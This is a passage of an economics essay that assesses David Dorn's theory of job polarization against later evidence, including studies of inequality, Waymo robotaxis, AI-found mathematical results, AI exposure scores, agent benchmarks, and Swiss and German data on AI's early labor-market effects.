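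Their objection about timing is harder to answer for the 1980s. Wage inequality rose quickly then, but Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006), in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, found that jobs in that decade grew faster the better they paid, and that employment polarized only in the 1990s. Dorn's charts treat 1980 to 2005 as a single period, so they don't show this difference. The local evidence partly supports him, since Autor and colleagues found that zones with a lot of routine work outside manufacturing were already losing routine jobs and gaining both abstract and manual ones in the 1980s.

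In the 2000s, low-wage jobs expanded but pay fell for the bottom tenth of earners, as Mishel notes in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*. Autor and Dorn's theory allows for this if demand for services grew too slowly. In that case, the rise in service wages from 1980 to 2005 is not a lasting feature of a computerized economy.

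Hunt and Nunn (2019) question whether American employment polarized at all. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, they sorted workers by their own hourly pay instead of their occupation's average. They found that the share of workers earning middle wages shrank because many more people earned high wages, while the share earning low wages fell slightly.

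That result is less damaging than it seems, since a general rise in pay moves people out of the bottom group whatever happens to the mix of occupations. Hunt and Nunn's finding about occupations is more serious. They found that the share of low-wage occupations rose only between 2002 and 2012, and that the earlier growth others had reported came from changes in the official occupation codes. If they are right, low-wage occupations began to expand about two decades after wage inequality did, and computers can't easily explain both.

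Changes to American occupation codes cannot explain the European figures, and routine work still declines when those changes are taken into account. The growth of low-paid jobs before 2002 is the American finding most open to doubt.

### From the mix of jobs to inequality

Dorn wants policymakers to care about polarization because he thinks it widens inequality among workers. In *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2025) question that link using data on American men aged 25 to 61. The variance of log wages, a standard measure of inequality, rose from 0.30 around 1980 to 0.49 around 2010.

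Changes in occupations' average pay contributed far more to the growth of inequality between occupations than workers' moves between them did. If workers had moved as they did but average pay in each occupation had stayed at its 1980 level, this inequality would have grown only about 9% as much.

They then built a model in which people choose among nine occupations according to their abilities and tastes. When only the demand for different occupations changed, inequality fell slightly. Nearly all of the rise in inequality came from wider pay gaps within occupations, for instance between an average lawyer and a very successful one. This suggests that the movement of jobs out of the middle is a poor explanation for why American wages became so unequal. It doesn't show that polarization was harmless, because the model leaves out women and the short-run losses of, say, an assembly worker who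 ends up waiting tables.

Computers may have widened inequality anyway. Bessen found larger pay gaps within occupations that used computers heavily, perhaps because only some workers learned the new skills. He estimates that this accounts for 40% of the growth since 1990 in the gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and the median. So Dorn could be right that computers made pay more unequal, but largely for a reason his essay doesn't discuss.

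### After 2005

Most of Dorn's American charts end in 2005. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and Summers found that polarization was strong from 2000 to 2010, continued more weakly until 2016, and then stopped, soon after Dorn published his account in December 2015. Between 2016 and 2022, the low- and middle-skilled shares of employment each fell by about two percentage points, while the high-skilled share rose by slightly more than four, according to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024).

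The newer pattern looks more like what skill-biased change would produce, with the best-paid work growing and everything else shrinking. Routine jobs did not come back. Retail sales employment fell by 25% in a decade, which Deming and colleagues think was probably due to better technology in online shopping. The pattern changed because low-paid service jobs, which had grown quickly in the 2000s, stalled in the early 2010s. Deming and colleagues attribute this less to automation than to rising wages for low-paid work.

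Those wage increases were large. According to the preprint *The Decline of Low-wage Jobs*, the share of American hourly workers earning less than $15 an hour, after adjusting for inflation, fell from 38% to 13% between 2014 and 2024. Pay in low-wage retail, food service and logistics jobs rose faster than in higher-status occupations, and wage inequality fell for the first time since 1980. Autor and Dorn's theory can explain rising pay at the bottom through growing demand for services, but that demand should also have created more service jobs. Higher pay with little or no job growth more likely means that employers were struggling to find workers or had to pay higher minimum wages.

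## What computers cannot do: the paper's outlook and the arrival of AI

Dorn's reassuring view of employment depends on there being plenty of work that computers do badly. On pages 26 and 27 he asks how long that will last. He expects machines to keep taking over new tasks, but gradually.

One reason is that a working prototype is a long way from a product in general use. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane had named truck driving as a job that computers couldn't easily do. By 2015 many people thought its automation was inevitable, but Dorn was less sure. Driverless cars could still be held back by difficult roads, high prices or unresolved legal questions. Supersonic airliners, maglev trains and solar vehicles had also once looked like breakthroughs, but none of them came into widespread use.

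Another reason is that most jobs are *task bundles*, sets of tasks that one worker performs. A truck driver also loads and unloads cargo, does the paperwork and makes small repairs, so a machine that only steers can't replace the driver. Employers can split some of these bundles, as banks did when cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, but not others. An autopilot flew a plane across the Atlantic in 1947, but almost seventy years later airlines still needed pilots on board in case an engine or instrument failed.

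Dorn thought computers would remain best at work with precisely defined steps, even as programmers found ways to define the steps of more tasks.

### The chair and the overturned table

Dorn allows for one exception, machine learning, which might bring a "paradigm shift" (p. 27) because a system that learns from examples doesn't need a programmer to write down the steps.

His example is recognising a chair. A conventional program might look for a raised surface, four legs and a backrest. It would find most chairs but miss those with three legs or no back. If the programmer loosened the rules, the program would count tables and cabinets as chairs. People can tell chairs from other furniture at a glance but find it surprisingly hard to explain how. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many labelled pictures or 3-D scans of chairs and other objects. The computer works out which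 features make an object more likely to be a chair, and uses them to classify objects it has not seen.

The essay shows two objects that a computer identified as chairs in a 2011 experiment. Both had a place to sit and something to lean on, but one was an overturned table. Dorn leaves open whether computers will ever fully understand what an object is for.

That question matters less for employment than it seems to. A hotel can use a robot that hardly ever throws away a jewellery box, even if the robot doesn't understand what the box is. The choice between a machine and a person depends on how often the machine makes mistakes, what those mistakes cost and whether a person would do better for the money. Machines can improve on all of these without anyone settling what understanding is.

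Dorn gives machine learning less than a page, and his conclusion doesn't mention it.

### Driverless cars eleven years later

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

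On November 11, however, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

The episode supports Dorn's list of obstacles, since it involved both a difficult road and a legal barrier. He was also right that the technology would take time. But unlike the maglev train, the driverless car already serves paying customers on a large scale, doing a task that the theory classed as manual and hard to automate.

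Taxis are easier to automate than trucks in one respect, because passengers get in and out by themselves. Cargo has to be loaded and unloaded, so Dorn's point about the rest of a truck driver's work still applies.

The prototype argument is much weaker for software. A car company has to build every car, but anyone with an internet connection can use a new language model on the day it comes out. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

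### New ideas without written rules

On page 15, Dorn writes that machines following a pre-specified program "cannot readily produce new ideas and inventions". By 2026 there were machines that could, and some of the clearest examples are in mathematics.

The Jacobian conjecture is an old problem about lists of polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. It held that if such a list stretches or shrinks volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another list of polynomials can always reverse it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

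A programmer could not have written down a procedure for finding the counterexample, because nobody had one, so the computer was doing more than a known calculation at a faster speed than a person.

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proposed answer can be checked exactly and a failed attempt does little harm. A manager who decides where to build a factory, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. One success in mathematics therefore doesn't prove that AI can do every abstract task, but it shows that computers can do some work for which nobody can write the rules. The theory's prediction that abstract work would stay with people rested mainly on the assumption that they could not.

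The kinds of work most open to automation have changed accordingly. In *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt*, Kläui and Siegenthaler (2025) scored occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Application programmers scored 0.94 and database specialists 0.91, while cleaners and caretakers scored about zero. Many of the highly exposed occupations require advanced qualifications and pay above-average wages, unlike the routine jobs that earlier computers replaced. Zehr (2026) reported a similar pattern for Germany in *Wie ersetzbar ist Ihr Job durch KI?*, using data on 400 occupations.

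These scores don't show which jobs will disappear. Computers let Dorn's bridge engineer finish calculations in far less than half the time, and the engineer benefited. The scores also cover only language models, so cleaners, who score zero, could still lose work to better robots.

### What should people learn now?

Dorn advised young people to get more education, and a different kind (pp. 24–25). Computers had beaten champions at chess and quiz shows, so schools should spend less time on memorization and mental arithmetic. They should use case studies and group work to teach problem solving and communication, because people were still better than computers at these.

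The principle of learning what machines do badly is reasonable, but what they do badly can change in less time than an education takes. Someone who was 15 in 2015 and went on to study software development would have graduated at about the time ChatGPT appeared, in November 2022. In Switzerland, unemployment among application programmers, software developers and systems analysts then rose almost twice as much as in occupations with little exposure to AI.

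Problem solving is still useful. Engineers are worse at arithmetic than a calculator, but they need to know when its answer makes no sense. Dorn recommended that machine operators learn the whole production process so that they could fix problems and suggest improvements, and someone who supervises an AI system needs similar knowledge. At a public discussion with Dorn, the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein argued that AI makes mistakes and that people with expertise must therefore check the results (summarized in Stöcklin, 2024, *We will not be redundant*). How many checkers a firm needs will depend on how often the AI is wrong.

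The advice on communication has held up better, at least where customers want to deal with a person. Dorn's support for vocational training that combines practical experience with schooling has also held up better, since much hands-on work has little exposure to language models. His broader advice to get more schooling is now harder to defend on the grounds he gave, though exposure scores don't show that a degree has stopped paying off.

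### Radiologists and the task-bundle argument

The argument about task bundles doesn't depend on computers needing written rules, so it could hold even if machine learning makes the rest of Dorn's outlook obsolete. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu defend a version of it in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. As quoted by Chicago Booth Review, they write that AI can automate one task "without automating the entire job", because most jobs consist of tasks that somebody has to perform together.

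Radiologists are the standard example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because within five years, or perhaps ten, machines would read scans better than radiologists did. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, which spot possible tumours, measure organs and help draft reports. But radiologists are in higher demand than before, and at some hospitals and imaging centres the backlog is more than a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide what is urgent, talk to colleagues and sign the report.

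This is good evidence against concluding that a job will disappear just because AI can do the task. It is weaker evidence that bundling saved the jobs, because an ageing population also needs more scans. If AI took over 40% of the work on each scan, six radiologists could do what ten did before, and all ten would keep their jobs only if the number of scans rose by about two thirds. Without enough growth in demand, an occupation can keep most of its tasks and still lose many of its workers. Bank tellers also needed growing demand, which came from new branches.

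A more serious problem is that AI no longer does only one task at a time. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which uses real freelance projects to test AI agents, systems that can carry out many steps of work on their own. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

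In Dorn's example, a truck driver's job was safe from automation partly because a machine that can steer can't do the paperwork. An AI agent that can finish a whole project isn't limited to one kind of task, at least for work on a computer.

A defender of the bundle argument can reply that a client has already separated a freelance project from other work. Somebody had to decide what to order and describe it, and somebody must check the result, which still falls short more than half the time. But those are a manager's tasks, so the reply offers the freelancer little comfort. Hardly any client would bother with an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time, but at 41.3% it may be worth trying one first and paying a person only when it fails.

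So the argument seems strongest for jobs that require someone to be physically present, take responsibility or deal with people, such as the pilot's job and much of the radiologist's. It is weakest for work that a client can describe in a message and receive as a file.

### Who has been affected so far

Kläui and Siegenthaler, of the KOF economic institute at ETH Zurich, looked for early effects of AI in Switzerland. They used monthly records of everyone registered as unemployed and nearly all online job advertisements, up to August 2025. They sorted occupations into thirds by exposure to AI and compared how each group fared before and after ChatGPT's release.

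Unemployment had followed similar trends in the three groups for years before diverging. Among people under 50, it rose about 27% more in the most exposed third than in the least exposed. This difference was somewhat smaller among older people. Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell by 38% relative to those for the least exposed, but Kläui and Siegenthaler are somewhat cautious about this number because a smaller gap had already opened in 2020, during the pandemic.

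The timing suggests AI is a cause, but there are other possible explanations. Programmers and software developers saw some of the largest increases, and an unrelated slump in the technology industry would produce much the same pattern. General office clerks, who would be at the greatest risk from computers under Dorn's theory, saw smaller relative increases or none.

Like the comparison of American commuting zones, the study can't give a national total. Overall Swiss employment grew by 7.4% between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, and AI may have contributed to this by making firms more productive.

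German evidence from 2026 is more specific about age. The Munich economic institute ifo compared employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), published on November 9, reports that employment of young people starting their careers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI while total employment remains stable. A month earlier, Ketheeswaran's *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026) had reported no general decline in German employment because of AI. The effect on younger workers was increasingly negative but still small compared with the effects of the business cycle.

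German employers who aren't hiring people at the start of their careers mostly give reasons other than AI. In a survey by ifo and the job platform Stepstone, 29% of personnel managers said they were not currently hiring such people. Only 4% of those managers, or about 1% of all the managers surveyed, named AI and automation as a reason, according to ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026).

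The survey probably misses some of AI's effect. Its question covers firms that hire no beginners at all, not those that hire five instead of ten. A manager whose staff get more done with AI may also just say that the firm doesn't need more people. But the survey is a good reason not to blame AI for every graduate who can't find a job. Almost any hiring slowdown hurts young people, because they are more likely to be looking for work, while older workers mostly need to keep the jobs they have.

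### Dorn and Autor on AI

Dorn was still relaxed about AI in 2024. He told Stöcklin, in *Less Inequality with AI*, that consulting firms overestimated the changes and overlooked the occupations that AI would create. He also repeated his point that the amount of work is not fixed, but this doesn't answer the worry that AI will do the new work too.

At the discussion with Bernstein, which the university reported in November 2024, Dorn said, "I don't see a revolution". He expected AI to help with individual tasks, such as writing, illustration and programming. He left open whether higher productivity would eventually put highly qualified people out of work, since this would depend on the field. In drug research, for instance, AI might find more promising substances, and firms might then expand because there are enough diseases left to treat.

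Autor was more optimistic about inequality. He argued that AI could give workers without elite training some of the expertise now held by doctors, lawyers and other professionals. A nurse might analyse X-ray images, for example. This could improve jobs in the middle of the labour market and partly reverse the polarization that computers had caused. Autor accepted that AI could also devalue expertise, as satellite navigation devalued taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets.

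Dorn found this plausible for some occupations but thought it too early to tell, because there were no relevant employment data. He said that inexperienced workers learn faster with AI. The German figures show fewer beginners at work in exposed occupations, even though faster learning might be expected to make them more attractive to employers. Perhaps firms give the AI to experienced staff and hire fewer juniors. This early evidence is not encouraging for Autor's idea, but it isn't a direct test, because the idea is about nurses and paralegals more than new graduates.

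In June 2025, Dorn (2025) wrote in *Globalization, automation, and the future of work* that concerns about job security were rising as AI reshaped workplaces. He was describing other people's worries and did not withdraw his forecast. He wrote this before the Swiss and German studies and the first *Remote Labor Index* results, so it is a poor guide to what he would say in late 2026.

Most of that article is about Chinese imports, and its findings are less reassuring than his remarks on AI. Few of the American factory workers who lost their jobs moved elsewhere to find new ones. In the Martinsville area of Virginia, where half of all jobs had been in furniture making, employment and earnings were much lower two decades later. Dorn called it a puzzle that workers had found it so hard to adapt.

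According to Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo thinks AI is following "the same playbook", but in offices instead of factories. Office workers may have an advantage, since many live in large cities with a wide choice of employers. But a furniture worker could look for a job in an industry that didn't compete with China, whereas if AI improves at many kinds of office work at once, an unemployed programmer may find that the obvious alternatives are shrinking too.
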